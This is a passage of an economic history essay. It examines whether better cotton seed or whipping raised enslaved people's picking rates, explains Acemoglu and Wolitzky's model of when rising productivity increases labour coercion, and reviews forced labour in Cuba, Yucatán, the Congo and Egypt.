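Baptist accepts the figures but denies that seeds were the main cause. In his book *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014) and again in the chapter *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* (2016), he argues that slaveholders on the cotton frontier set a minimum weight of cotton for each person to pick, whipped those who fell short, and raised the minimum once a person could meet it. To avoid the whip, people had to find faster ways of using their hands or reveal a speed they had been hiding.

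He relies on testimony from people who had picked cotton. Charles Ball, whom a trader had marched from Maryland to South Carolina, picked 38 pounds on his first day in 1805, while most of the other men picked 50 to 60. Ball understood that 38 pounds was now his minimum. Israel Campbell's owner in Mississippi demanded 100 pounds and promised a lash for every pound short. When Campbell picked about 90 and hid, the owner came looking for him with a lantern, a bullwhip and four stakes. John Brown began with a minimum of 100 pounds and, "driven in this way", reached 160. Brown's owner in Georgia also held races for prizes such as an old hat, then set everyone's work by the winner's speed.

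Baptist counts about twenty such accounts from the nineteenth century and about thirty from interviews in the 1930s. He argues that nobody had prompted the witnesses. The white abolitionists who edited the early narratives mostly believed that slave labour was inefficient and had little interest in how it became faster. The interviewers of the 1930s, many of them white southerners, had lists of questions that usually did not cover the weighing of cotton.

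That is strong evidence that quotas and whipping were widespread, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase over sixty years. Ball described the scale, the slate and the whip in 1805, when people were picking least. Baptist finds that the quotas in the testimony rose along with the weights in the picking books, but this would also have happened if planters raised quotas because the plants had improved.

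Baptist also points out that British officials took American seed, gins and even planters to India, yet Indian cotton still could not compete. He concludes that this was because India lacked American slavery. Another possible reason is that breeders had adapted the American plants to the soil and climate of the South, as Olmstead and Rhode stress.

### What the daily weights imply about quotas

The weight of cotton a person picked in a day rose as the bolls opened, peaked in late September and then fell as the days shortened. Damp or a poor field could reduce it on any day. *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told* (Murray, Olmstead, Logan and colleagues, 2015) contains several reviews of Baptist's book from the *Journal of Economic History*. In it, Olmstead wrote that the amount one person picked could change by 30 per cent or more from one day to the next.

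A quota that only goes up does not fit such a pattern. Suppose a woman picks 100 pounds on Monday, 140 on Tuesday in a good field, 95 on Wednesday and 120 on Thursday. If Tuesday's weight becomes her quota, she misses it on both of the next two days, however hard she works. In their 2020 draft, Olmstead and Rhode applied such rules to the real weights. In the mildest version, the quota started afresh each season and rose only when a picker beat it by more than 20 pounds, and then only half the time. Pickers would still have missed it about three days out of four, so to enforce it by whipping, planters would have had to whip nearly everyone most of the time.

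Written lists of quotas are very rare, and the few that survive do not show quotas rising steadily. On the Hillyer plantation in Georgia, the quotas for 1818 were round numbers that stayed the same all season, and people met them in only 6 per cent of the daily records. Tait lowered his quotas in 1824 because long rains had damaged the cotton.

Olmstead and Rhode add an argument from economic theory, known as the ratchet effect. Workers who know that a good day will raise tomorrow's quota have a reason to hold back today. Baptist's witnesses suggest that slaveholders knew this, since they used the races and the whipping in the field to find out how fast people could pick.

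So the evidence is compatible with a quota that planters adjusted to conditions, but it counts against one that never fell. Ball himself wrote that a day's work was 60 pounds in a good field and as little as 30 in a bad one. A planter who made such allowances could still demand nearly as much as a person could pick.

### Whether force increased

The economic historian Hansen (2015), in *Even More on Capitalism and Slavery*, separates two ways picking could have sped up. Slaveholders could have driven people closer to the most they could physically pick, or better cotton plants could have raised that maximum. Olmstead and Rhode take the second view and assume that slaveholders used force throughout. Baptist takes the first, which requires planters in 1801 to have accepted a quarter of the picking rate their successors got. Olmstead finds this hard to believe, because slavery was already extremely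 violent in 1800.

Part of the increase may have come from pickers who learned the work as children. Ball wrote in his narrative that a man who first saw a cotton field at twenty-five would never become a "crack picker". Many of the early pickers had come from tobacco country as adults, and their children, who grew up picking, would have been faster. In the newer states most of the rise came before 1840, which fits the first generation raised in the cotton fields but also fits the spread of Mexican seed.

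Picking rates barely changed for Sea Island cotton, the long-fibred kind grown on the coast, although planters there also had whips. Olmstead complains that Baptist reproduced the graph for upland cotton without the one for Sea Island. In a blog post, *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015), Baptist replied that coastal planters used the task system, in which people could stop once they had done a fixed amount, so there was no reason to expect their output to rise. The sociologist John Clegg responded in a comment on the post that planters in both regions generally set picking by task. Another commenter noted that the delicate Sea Island fibre needed careful handling, so planters had less to gain from faster picking. Sea Island cotton is a poor test of either explanation, because the plant was different and the work may have been organised differently too.

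*Baptism by Blood Cotton*, by the pseudonymous economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus, tries to estimate the most that harder work could have contributed. It uses Fogel and Engerman's estimate of how much more large plantations produced than small farms in 1860, a difference Fogel attributed to harder work in each hour. If plantations in 1800 were like the small farms of 1860, harder work could at most have doubled picking per hour, and something else must account for the other doubling. But this limit depends on a guess about 1800 and a disputed estimate for 1860.

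Historians cannot tell whether force increased between 1800 and 1860, because they have no comparable records of punishments from those years. According to Jonathan Pritchett, another of the reviewers, only one planter, Bennet Barrow of Louisiana, recorded how often and how severely he whipped people. Fogel and Engerman used Barrow's records to argue that whipping was rare, and Baptist used them to argue that it was common. Better plants were probably the larger cause, since Olmstead and Rhode can show the plants' effect on particular plantations, while an increase in force is only inferred.

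Baptist now accepts that seeds were part of the reason. Trevon Logan, an economic historian descended from people enslaved in the Cotton South, argues in the same set of reviews that the two explanations can both be true, because even cotton that was easier to pick "still had to be picked at breakneck speed".

### Picking after emancipation

If the whip was the main cause, picking should have slowed after slavery ended in 1865. Baptist says picking rates appear to have stopped rising and may have fallen. In *The Baptist Question Redux* (2015), Pseudoerasmus objects that Baptist relies on figures for southern farming as a whole, which are weak evidence about picking. Hansen suspects that rates fell but points out that both sides would expect this, since both believe slaveholders forced people to work faster than they would have chosen.

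The few direct figures show that people could pick quickly without slavery. At Oakland in October 1866, twenty freed men and women averaged 157 pounds over two days, compared with 74 pounds for October in the 1810s. Pseudoerasmus calculates that southern pickers between 1909 and 1936 averaged 130 to 156 pounds in a day of ten to twelve hours, more than enslaved people averaged in 1860.

Later workers had better plants, though, so picking the same weight of cotton does not mean they worked as hard. In *A Time (Not) Apart* (2015), Logan studied his family's cotton-picking records from Mississippi between 1952 and 1965. The children in his family picked, on average, a little over 95 per cent as much as enslaved children in the same region in the 1850s. If cotton had become any easier to pick since the 1850s, the enslaved children must have been working harder.

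### Who received the gain

Both sides agree that slaveholders routinely whipped people for picking too little and that output per person rose several times over. Neither disputes that the pickers had no claim on the increase. Some received a cup of sugar or a little money as a prize, but only if the owner chose to give it.

As with the gin, the gain went instead to slaveholders and, through cheaper cotton, to mill owners and buyers of cloth. The real price of cotton fell by 0.5 per cent a year between 1800 and 1860, or about a quarter in all, according to Olmstead and Rhode's figures. Baptist puts the fall at three-quarters.

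To the extent that seeds caused the speed-up, they were a second labour-saving technology, after the gin, that did not lighten work. Tait's list shows that when he planted cotton that was easier to pick, he raised the daily task by a quarter. A free picker paid a fixed rate per pound could have earned a quarter more or gone home earlier.

To the extent that force raised output, the figures overstate technology's contribution. The picking books recorded pounds per day, not hours or effort. Pseudoerasmus gives the example of a picking day that lengthened from eight hours to twelve while the daily weight rose from 25 pounds to 100. Output per day would have risen fourfold but output per hour only 2.7-fold, and the rest of the increase would have come from four more hours of the picker's own time.

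## When higher productivity leads employers to use more force

The cotton South had plenty of fertile land and few people willing to work it for someone else. Domar (1969) argues in *The Causes of Slavery* that this combination encourages slavery or serfdom. Many historians of medieval Europe believed instead that scarce workers could bargain their way out of serfdom. Economists have since worked out how both views could be right, and the same reasoning helps explain when a better technology leads employers to use more force.

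### Scarce workers in Russia and in England

Domar, an economist at MIT, began with Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 but serfs a hundred years later. The government in Moscow could not pay for its wars out of taxes, so it gave land to the men who fought for it and expected them to live off the peasants' work. After it conquered the Volga region, large numbers of peasants left the centre of the country for the better soil there. Landowners competed for those who stayed. The smaller landowners were outbid by the richest ones, so they pressed the government to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did.

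Suppose land is free and a family can grow 100 bushels of grain on a farm of its own. The family will not work for a landowner for less than 100 bulshels. It would produce only about 100 for him too, so he would have nothing left after paying them. He can live off his estate only if something prevents the family from leaving. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. Which two it has depends on the government. The American North, for example, had free land, and its farmers remained free.

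Domar also doubted that technical progress would end slavery by making free labour more productive. In an invented example, a free worker produces 100 and costs 60 in wages, while an enslaved worker produces 80 and costs 30 to keep. The owner keeps 40 from the first and 50 from the second. Better tools then raise their output to 150 and 110. Competition raises the free wage to 100, but the enslaved worker still costs 30. The free worker's lead in output has grown from 20 to 40, yet the owner now keeps 50 from the free worker and 80 from the enslaved one. Domar's own example of an invention that made slavery more profitable was Whitney's gin.

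The Black Death was harder for him to explain. The plague reached Western Europe in the late 1340s and made labour very scarce, yet serfdom there declined. The usual explanation, from the historian Michael Postan and the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas, is that survivors could take over vacant farms or find work in towns, so lords could no longer hold them on the old terms (summarised in Klein and Ogilvie 2018, *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*).

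Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use here. He suggested that English landowners were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. He also wondered whether landowners had switched to raising sheep, which need few workers, but he found that England's legal wool exports fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400.

In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner rejected both accounts. Population had fallen in Eastern Europe too, but lords there had made serfdom harsher, which historians call the second serfdom. Brenner argued that labour scarcity could not explain either outcome, because it had come before both freedom in the west and harsher serfdom in the east.

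### An employer who can pay and threaten

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Acemoglu and Wolitzky proposed a way to resolve this dispute, using a model of one employer and one worker. The employer first decides how much force to prepare, which may mean guns, guards or influence over the courts. He then promises the worker a wage if the work succeeds and threatens punishment if it fails.

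She can refuse and run away, in which case she gets her outside option, ū, minus the harm the employer can do to her before she escapes, g. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort, a, is also the probability that the work succeeds. Success brings in Px, the price of the product times the amount produced. The employer sees whether the work succeeded but not how hard she tried. A planter weighing a picker's basket was in much the same position, since the basket could be light because the picker was slow or because the field was damp.

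The employer picks a and g to make this as large as possible:

Pxa − a[(1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g] − ηχ(g)

The first term is his average revenue. The expression in square brackets is the wage he pays after a success. This wage has to cover the cost of her effort, c(a), compensate her for the risk of punishment, (1 − a)c′(a), and leave her with ū − g, just enough to stop her from running away. Here c′(a) is the cost of a little more effort. The last term is the cost of force. It rises faster and faster as g grows, and η is low where the law favours the employer.

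The worker ends up with ū − g, however much she produces. Productivity affects her only by changing how much force the employer uses.

Each extra unit of force lets the employer cut the wage he pays for a success by one unit, but he saves that money only when the work succeeds. If a threat cuts the wage by £1, an employer whose worker succeeds nine times in ten saves 90 pence on average, while one whose worker succeeds one time in ten saves 10 pence. Effort makes success more likely, so effort and force are complements: more of one makes the other more valuable to the employer. When the product becomes more valuable, the employer wants more effort, and force then saves him more in wages.

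### Pay doubles and the worker is worse off

An example needs definite costs. Let c(a) = −ln(1 − a) − a and χ(g) = g²/2, with η = 1 and a fixed price. The employer then does best by setting g equal to a, and effort follows from

Px − ū = a/(1 − a) − a − ln(1 − a)

The right-hand side rises with a, so effort and force both increase with the gap between the value of a success and the outside option. The table gives three cases. Average pay is the wage for a success times the chance of success, and average punishment is the punishment for a failure times the chance of failure.

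| | Px = 1.5, ū = 0.5 | Px = 3, ū = 0.5 | Px = 3, ū = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (a) | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Force (g) | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Average pay | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Cost of effort to the worker | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Average punishment | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Worker's welfare (ū − g) | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.16 |

Welfare is pay minus both punishment and the burden of effort, apart from small rounding differences. When the value of a success doubles, the worker's average pay more than doubles, but her welfare falls from 0.04 to −0.17. She works much harder and fails less often, but the punishment for each failure rises from about 0.19 to 1.11.

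In the model, employers who use more force may also pay more, which is relevant to an old argument about American slavery. The economists Fogel and Engerman, who calculated that large plantations were unusually productive, also found that enslaved people often received an income close to that of comparable free workers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that even if this is correct, the enslaved could have been far worse off, because the income came with more work and more punishment.

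Force also harms the worker more than it benefits the employer. In the second case, if nobody could punish her for turning the job down, the employer would earn about 0.95 and she would have 0.50. With force he earns 1.16 and she has −0.17, so he gains 0.21 and she loses 0.67. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, in their model, force always lowers the combined payoff of the employer and the worker.

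### Why scarcity freed some serfs and bound others

A shortage of workers changes both Px and ū. Fewer workers produce less, which raises the price of the product and gives each employer more reason to use force. This price effect is close to Domar's argument. But a shortage also raises what workers could earn in towns or on vacant land, and this outside-option effect reduces force, as Postan and North thought.

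In the model, an employer uses less force when the worker has a better alternative elsewhere. He has to pay her more for each success, so he settles for less effort. She then succeeds less often, so threatening her saves him less in wages.

Whether a shortage of workers leads employers to use more force depends on whether it raises the value of what workers produce by more than it improves their alternatives elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that after the Black Death, western peasants gained good alternatives. In the east, population fell while western buyers wanted more eastern grain, and the towns were few and weak. The same shortage of workers could therefore have weakened serfdom in England and strengthened it in Poland.

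Klein and Ogilvie tested this on 11,670 serf villages in eighteenth-century Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Because all the villages were in one country, differences between national governments could not affect the comparison. In most villages, 10 per cent more land per household was associated with 2 to 3 per cent more forced labour by people working without animals, and 5 to 10 per cent more by people working with them. So the price effect was stronger. Being near a large town did almost nothing to reduce forced labour, probably because townspeople restricted the crafts and trades that serfs could take up.

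Lords could demand only so much forced labour. Where land was very plentiful, forced labour rose less with each extra hectare, because serfs needed most of their time just to stay alive. After the Thirty Years War, lords temporarily excused some nearly empty villages from forced labour.

These figures measure how much lords demanded of people who were already serfs, so they provide little evidence about how serfdom began. Heavy demands may also have driven families away, which would have left more land for each household that stayed. Even so, the pattern is evidence against Brenner's view that scarcity had no effect.

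Good evidence also supports the outside-option effect. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2020) studied 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. Where avoiding plantation work became easier for smallholders, for reasons the planters did not control, imprisonment fell and farm wages rose. Statistically, the fall in coercion accounts for most of the rise in wages.

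A worker's outside option also depends on what other employers do, because a runaway may fall into the hands of another one who uses force. If γ is the chance of this, and G is the force that a typical employer uses, then

ū = free wage − [γ/(1 − γ)] × G

If she has a 50% chance of being captured, her outside option is lower than the free wage by the full amount G. Each employer who adds guards therefore makes it easier for his neighbours to coerce their workers.

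Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that a scarcity of workers can also reduce force in another way. Employers who have to pay for forts and guards before they find any workers may not bother where there are few people to coerce. This fits an earlier finding by Acemoglu and two co-authors that European colonisers were more likely to set up forced labour where the population was dense.

### Machines inside and outside the coerced sector

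Doubling output has the same effect in the formula as doubling the price. A technology that makes only coerced workers more productive therefore moves them from the first column of the table to the second. Better cotton plants were one such technology. On Olmstead and Rhode's figures, daily picking quadrupled while the real price of cotton fell by only about a quarter, so the value of a day's picking roughly tripled, but enslaved people's chances of escape did not improve as much.

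If the model is right, planters with better seed had more reason to drive enslaved people harder. Better seed could then have been a cause of whipping, although the two sides in the dispute over picking speeds have usually treated seeds and the whip as rival explanations. Nobody can check this directly because records of punishment are lacking. The argument also depends on the price of cotton. If the price fell by three-quarters, as Baptist believes, a day's picking was worth no more in 1860 than in 1801. That is hard to reconcile with the steep rise in what planters paid for field hands.

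A new technology can also lower the product's price so much that employers gain less from using force. If every producer adopts it and buyers want little more than before, the value of a worker's output (Px) falls even though output (x) has risen. Cotton planters avoided this because British mills kept buying.

A technology that raises productivity outside the coerced sector can help coerced workers by raising their outside option, ū. In the example, a ū of about 0.7 would undo the harm from doubling Px, and at 0.8 the worker is better off than she was at the start. She still faces more force than in the first case (0.64 against 0.46), but her outside option has improved by more than the force has increased.

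Better jobs elsewhere help coerced workers only if they can reach them. Factories in Massachusetts raised the demand for free workers, but they did little for enslaved people in Mississippi, whom owners could legally pursue and recapture. New machines elsewhere can also make things worse for coerced workers by raising the price of what they produce. Spinning machines in Lancashire did this to enslaved people in the American South by increasing demand for the cotton they grew. Researchers have also found signs of this price effect in Egypt during the cotton boom of the 1860s and in British prosecutions of workers who left their jobs.

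### Competition among slaveholders

No other employer in the model competes for the worker, so without force she would get 0.5 whether Px was 1.5 or 3. Free workers usually gain more, because employers compete to hire them.

Slaveholders competed too, but for the right to own people. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) describes the economist Suresh Naidu's argument that this made the market for enslaved workers closer to textbook competition than the market for free workers. A free worker may stay in a badly paid job because she likes the place or wants to be near her family. This lets her employer pay her less than the value of what she produces, a form of market power called monopsony. Slaveholders could ignore such attachments, so enslaved people were more readily moved to where they produced the most.

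The buyer who offers the most for a coerced worker is usually the one for whom the worker will produce the most. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, that buyer will also use the most force, so the worker is better off with a less productive owner. American slave traders moved people to the more productive new cotton states. If the model is right, the people they sold faced more force there, as well as losing their families.

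Allen and colleagues built a much larger model of the American economy in 1860, using census records of free and enslaved people. Enslaved people were more likely to live far from the northern border, where escape was harder, and in places with more malaria, which free workers tended to avoid. In the model, ending slavery raises total output by 9.1 per cent, largely because people move out of southern farming and to the North. So even if slaveholders moved people efficiently among themselves, the country produced less than it could have.

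The gain to the enslaved is far larger, equal to a wage rise of nearly 1,200 per cent. The biggest part comes from choosing how hard to work, which on its own would have been worth a 361 per cent rise. Keeping what they earned would have added a further 81 per cent, and choosing where to live and what to do a further 55 per cent. These figures depend heavily on an estimate that free people work only a little more when pay rises, which implies that it would have taken a lot of money to get anyone to accept a slave's workload. But the estimate comes from army payments for free and enslaved labour at the same forts, and it is similar to modern estimates. Comparing food and clothing would miss most of this harm.

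### Work that force does badly

Force is less useful where the work needs care. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguished tasks that depend mainly on effort from those that depend mainly on carefulness. Fear and anger can make people dig or carry faster, but they do not help them think clearly, and a resentful worker can ruin a vineyard or an expensive tool. In the silver mines of Potosí, in colonial South America, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while skilled free men cut it from the seam.

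Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern differently. When a coerced worker learns a skill that is useful only to her present employer, she becomes more valuable to him, so he uses more force and she is worse off, which gives her a reason to avoid learning it. But she has a strong reason to learn skills she could use elsewhere, because having better alternatives helps her directly and also leads her employer to use less force.

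Owners could still use enslaved people for skilled work if they offered rewards. Rihll (2021), in *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, argues that enslaved craftsmen in Greece and Rome tried to become more productive because they hoped to earn their freedom. A technology that requires more careful work may therefore lead owners to treat enslaved people less harshly without ending slavery.

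The cotton gin, by contrast, replaced much of the foot ginners' skilled work and increased the demand for field hands. This shifted enslaved labour towards work in which force was most profitable.

### When the law can change

The link between productivity and force depends on the employer being unable to see a worker's effort directly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if he could dictate her effort, he would still use force to hold down her pay, but the amount of force would not depend on the price of her output or on her outside option. The link is therefore probably weaker in a closely watched gang than among people who work alone.

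In the model, the employer also never has to carry out the threat g, because the worker accepts the terms, and the punishments the employer does inflict for failure do not reduce his profits. In practice, a badly injured person could not work, which gave even a brutal owner some reason to hold back.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's most important simplification is to treat the law as fixed. The cost of force, η, depends on whether slavery is legal and whether sheriffs return runaways. But employers who profit from force have a reason to use their money and votes to keep that cost low. A new technology that makes coerced workers more valuable strengthens that reason, so the law may become harsher as well. Domar noticed that American planters used better methods and more capital than Russian or Latin American landowners, but defended slavery "with much greater zeal".

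## Forced labour in countries that supplied industry with raw materials

A new machine can increase forced labour thousands of miles away, as English spinning machines did in the American South. If an invention makes a raw material more valuable, suppliers want more people to grow or gather it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies that employers will use more force if those people cannot leave.

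Those who gained from forced labour could easily overlook it because it happened far away. A farmer in Iowa who bought a wheat harvester in 1890 got his crop in with fewer hired hands. He never met the Maya workers who cut the leaves used to make the harvester's twine, and they could not bargain with him for a share of what he saved.

### Steam mills and railways in Cuba

Sugar cane spoils soon after it is cut, so a planter gained little from growing more than his mill could crush. Cuban planters began to replace oxen with steam engines around 1820, and by 1860 about 70% of mills ran on steam. Railways, the first of which opened in 1837, made it cheap to send sugar to port from inland, where planters could clear new land. But people still cut the cane by hand, so bigger mills needed more people in the fields.

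Most of those people were enslaved. The number of enslaved people rose from about 200,000 in 1817 to more than 430,000 in 1841. Annual sugar output grew from roughly 50,000 tons around 1820 to more than 400,000 in 1860. Spain had agreed to end the slave trade from 1820, but Gardner (2023), in *Slavery, Coercion, and Economic Development in Sub-Saharan Africa*, names Cuba among the places that remained significant markets for captive Africans. Between 1847 and 1874, planters also brought in about 125,000 Chinese men on eight-year contracts, which few could escape.

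In Cuba, the machines stood on the same sugar estates as the coerced workers. In 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose against the planters of what was then the world's largest sugar exporter. Cuban planters were already growing more sugar to take its place before they had working steam engines, so the machines were not the first cause of the expansion. Steam and railways then let the planters expand production much further.

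Spain began to free some enslaved people in Cuba in 1870, replaced slavery there with a compulsory apprenticeship in 1880, and ended the apprenticeship in 1886. By the early 1890s Cuba was producing about a million tons of sugar a year, so the mills could evidently run without slavery.

### Binder twine and debt in Yucatán

The harvester in Iowa was a binder, a machine that cut wheat and tied it into sheaves. In 1878, American manufacturers introduced a version that tied the sheaves with twine. They needed cheap twine that would rot, and found a suitable fibre in henequen, an agave with long, tough leaves that grows in the Mexican state of Yucatán.

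Maya families had scraped the fibre out of henequen leaves by hand for centuries. In the late 1850s a Yucatecan, José Esteban Solís, invented a mechanical rasper for a state government competition. Alston, Mattiace and Nonnenmacher (2008), in *Coercion, Culture and Debt Contracts*, compare the rasper to the cotton gin. Scraping had been the slowest step, but now the bottleneck was weeding the fields and cutting the leaves. Each cutter typically cut about 2,000 leaves a day. Unlike sugar, henequen needed this work nearly all year.

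Yucatán's exports of the fibre rose from less than 6 million kilograms in 1875 to 81 million in 1900. The historian Gilbert Joseph estimates that the number of debt peons rose from about 21,000 in 1880 to 80,000 in 1900 and 125,000 in 1910.

A young man usually went into debt when he married, because the estate owner lent him the cost of the wedding. Neither expected him to repay it. Mexico's constitution of 1857 had banned peonage, but under state laws of 1843 and 1882 an owner could prosecute a peon who left without paying. The police could also arrest another landowner who hid him.

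Owners also made the alternatives worse. By one estimate they took over 134,000 hectares of village land in the three decades after 1878, and they controlled many of the sinkholes that supplied water. Peons were exempt from militia service and unpaid road work, both of which Maya villagers dreaded. Joining an estate was therefore often the least bad choice. Leaving became harder during the boom because the railway and the telegraph helped the authorities catch runaways.

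Writers have disagreed about peonage since the American journalist John Kenneth Turner claimed in 1910 that it held five million Mexicans, a third of the population. Most historians now think it was uncommon in Mexico as a whole but pervasive in Yucatán, though they still dispute how harsh it was there. The historian Herbert Nickel argues that the grim picture comes largely from a few travellers and from revolutionaries who wanted to justify overthrowing the government. In his sample of 1,542 debts, the median was 133 pesos, no more than peons owed elsewhere in Mexico once he allowed for Yucatán's higher wages. Other historians point to court records of beatings, some fatal, and to peons who burned fields and killed an owner.

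Alston and colleagues take a middle position, seeing the loans as partly gifts that bought loyalty. At the one estate they studied, Itzincab Cámara, the owner gave widows a peso a week and paid resident workers 50% more than outsiders for weeding the same area. The published version of the study, *Coercion, Culture, and Contracts* (Alston, Mattiace and Nonnenmacher, 2009), adds that more productive workers ran up larger debts. This is consistent with the loans being rewards, but it also means that owners had the strongest legal hold over the workers they most wanted to keep. Itzincab Cámara was also probably one of the milder estates. In the 2008 version, Alston and colleagues concede that, because labour was scarce throughout the boom, workers would have had more bargaining power if conditions outside the estates had been less coercive.

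Peonage ended with the Mexican Revolution, though not at once. In September 1914 a new governor, Eleuterio Ávila, cancelled the peons' obligation to stay. Within two weeks he required anyone leaving to give fifteen days' notice and settle on another estate or in a town in Yucatán. His government also prosecuted workers who urged others to go. His successor removed these limits early in 1915, but a revolt supported by planters drove him out within weeks. An army from central Mexico then restored the reforms.

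The years that followed provide some of the best evidence on whether henequen production needed peonage. Mattiace and Nonnenmacher (2014), in *The Organization of Hacienda Labor during the Mexican Revolution*, found that workers of all ages left the estates while output and investment kept rising. Some moved to nearby towns and hired themselves out in groups, and owners recruited replacements from central Mexico. Unusually high henequen prices made it easier to pay for free labour in those years, although high prices had also been the owners' original reason for wanting peons.

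### Tyres and rubber quotas in the Congo

The air-filled rubber tyre, which came into use around 1890, made cycling and later motoring comfortable and sharply raised the demand for natural rubber. Much of the wild rubber grew in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned personally from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 he granted two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in two northern river basins. He was the majority shareholder in both companies.

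The rubber came from a forest vine, so the companies needed almost no equipment and spent money mainly on controlling people. Their agents counted the men in each village and demanded about four kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. As the nearby vines ran out, men in one district were spending ten of every fourteen days in the forest.

Armed sentries enforced the quotas. A company post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and up to a hundred more lived in the surrounding villages. They whipped or killed men who brought in too little, and held their families hostage. Soldiers had to produce a human hand for each bullet they fired, to prove they had not wasted it. Chiefs who resisted were deposed or killed. In July 1902 one post held 44 chiefs prisoner.

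By 1905 the companies had nearly exhausted the rubber, and reports of the atrocities had caused an outcry in Europe. This was a rare case in which people in the buying countries learned who was suffering to supply them. The companies left in 1906, and Belgium took over the colony in 1908. Because the rubber was already scarce, it is hard to tell how much the outcry achieved by itself. *After Red Rubber*, a study of three violent episodes in one forest district between 1908 and 1914, supports historians who doubt that Belgian rule brought an immediate break with the past.

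*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) cites historians' estimates that 10 million people, about half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920. The figure is very uncertain because nobody had counted the whole population at the start. It also covers the entire colony over forty years, while the two rubber companies operated in only part of it for fourteen. Some people died of hunger, because men in the forest could not tend their fields, and others died of sleeping sickness, which spread among weakened people.

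Lowes and Montero studied whether the rubber years still affect people who live there. Leopold's officials had drawn the companies' boundaries along river basins before Europeans had mapped the interior, so villages just inside and just outside were probably much alike in 1892. Using surveys from 2007 and 2014, they compared people on either side of the boundaries. Those just inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, where the average was five, and were about 26 per cent less wealthy. Women and children there were also shorter for their age.

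This may be partly because the companies removed chiefs who protected their villages and appointed men who would enforce quotas. Village chiefs inside the old boundary are still 35 percentage points less likely to be elected than those outside it, and they do less to maintain roads and schools. Yet people whose families come from this area trust others more and are more willing to share money, perhaps because their families had to rely on one another.

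Comparing neighbouring villages cannot rule out every other explanation. Some people must have fled across the boundary during the rubber years, and no records show how many. The study also measures the effect of company rule rather than the effect of the tyre, because villages outside the boundary experienced the same rise in demand for rubber.

### Cotton and coercion in Egypt

In Cuba, Yucatán and the Congo, coercion grew along with demand, but land laws, colonial rule and other conditions were also changing. Egypt offers a better test because foreign demand for its cotton rose suddenly and sharply for reasons unrelated to Egypt. The American Civil War cut off the world's main supply from 1861 to 1865, and the price soared. Because a war rather than an invention caused this boom, the Egyptian evidence can show whether higher demand for a raw material leads to more coercion, but not how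 much any machine raises demand.

Egypt grew cotton with long, high-quality fibres, and its output quadrupled by 1865. *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor* (Saleh, 2024) investigated who did the extra work. Landholders had two sources of coerced labour. Anyone with enough money could buy people whom slave raiders had captured, mostly in Sudan. Only the Ottoman-Egyptian elite, who owned the large estates, could use the state's soldiers to force local peasants to work for them. In 1848 about 1 per cent of the rural population were slaves and about 7 per cent lived on large estates. Before the cotton boom, few landholders used slaves in farming.

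Saleh sampled about 80,000 people from each of the handwritten censuses of 1848 and 1868, which listed every member of a household, including slaves. The 1868 returns for more than half of the rural provinces are missing, so he used the 25 districts that appear in both years. He then compared changes between the two censuses in districts where cotton grew well with changes in districts where it grew badly or not at all. If slaves per household had risen by 0.20 in the first group and 0.01 in the second, for instance, he would attribute the difference of 0.19 to the boom. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

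The table gives his main estimates. The last column shows how much more each figure changed in a district with high cotton yields than in one with none.

| | Average in 1848 | Extra change by 1868 where cotton grew well |
|---|---|---|
| Slaves per household | 0.05 | +0.19 |
| Free households that owned slaves | 1% | +7 percentage points |
| Household heads who worked as hired farm labourers or sharecroppers | 10% | −13 percentage points |
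| People living on each large estate | – | +61 |

The number of enslaved people in the countryside rose from 39,762 to 144,592 in twenty years. Most buyers were village headmen with medium-sized farms, and headmen in cotton districts gained about three more slaves each than headmen elsewhere. The censuses did not record what work slaves did, but most of the additional slaves in the countryside were males of working age. In the cities, where slaves were mainly domestic servants, three-quarters were female.

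The evidence that the elite also coerced more peasants is weaker. Saleh's sample contains only 29 large estates. When he reassigned cotton yields to districts at random, he got a result as strong as his estimate for the estates 37 per cent of the time, but almost never got one as strong as his estimate for slaves per household. The share of rural people living on large estates also fell, from 7 to 3 per cent.

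Saleh replies that the estates became fewer but bigger and harsher. In 1848 most of their residents were peasants who had to work without pay until they cleared their tax debts and could get their land back. By 1868 most lived on land that the ruler, Khedive Ismail, had taken permanently, and estates in cotton districts had added soldiers and guards. So coercion probably became more severe for the people on these estates, even though fewer people lived on them.

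He also argues that the two kinds of coercion reinforced each other. A headman whose neighbours had to work on a large estate could not hire them, so he had more reason to buy slaves. Headmen in cotton districts that already had large estates in 1848 did buy more slaves, though this finding rests on only 123 households. Workers who remained free to sell their labour seem to have gained from the labour shortage. A farm labourer's average daily wage rose from 0.72 piasters in 1840–41 to 1.85 in 1873, before adjusting for inflation.

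The main weakness of the comparison is that there is no census from before 1848. Cotton districts had fewer slaves than others that year, and Saleh cannot check directly whether they were already catching up before the war. He tried to reconstruct the earlier trend from the ages of slaves in the census, and he adjusted for a grain boom in the 1850s and the forced labour that built the Suez Canal. Slavery still grew much faster in the cotton districts than elsewhere.

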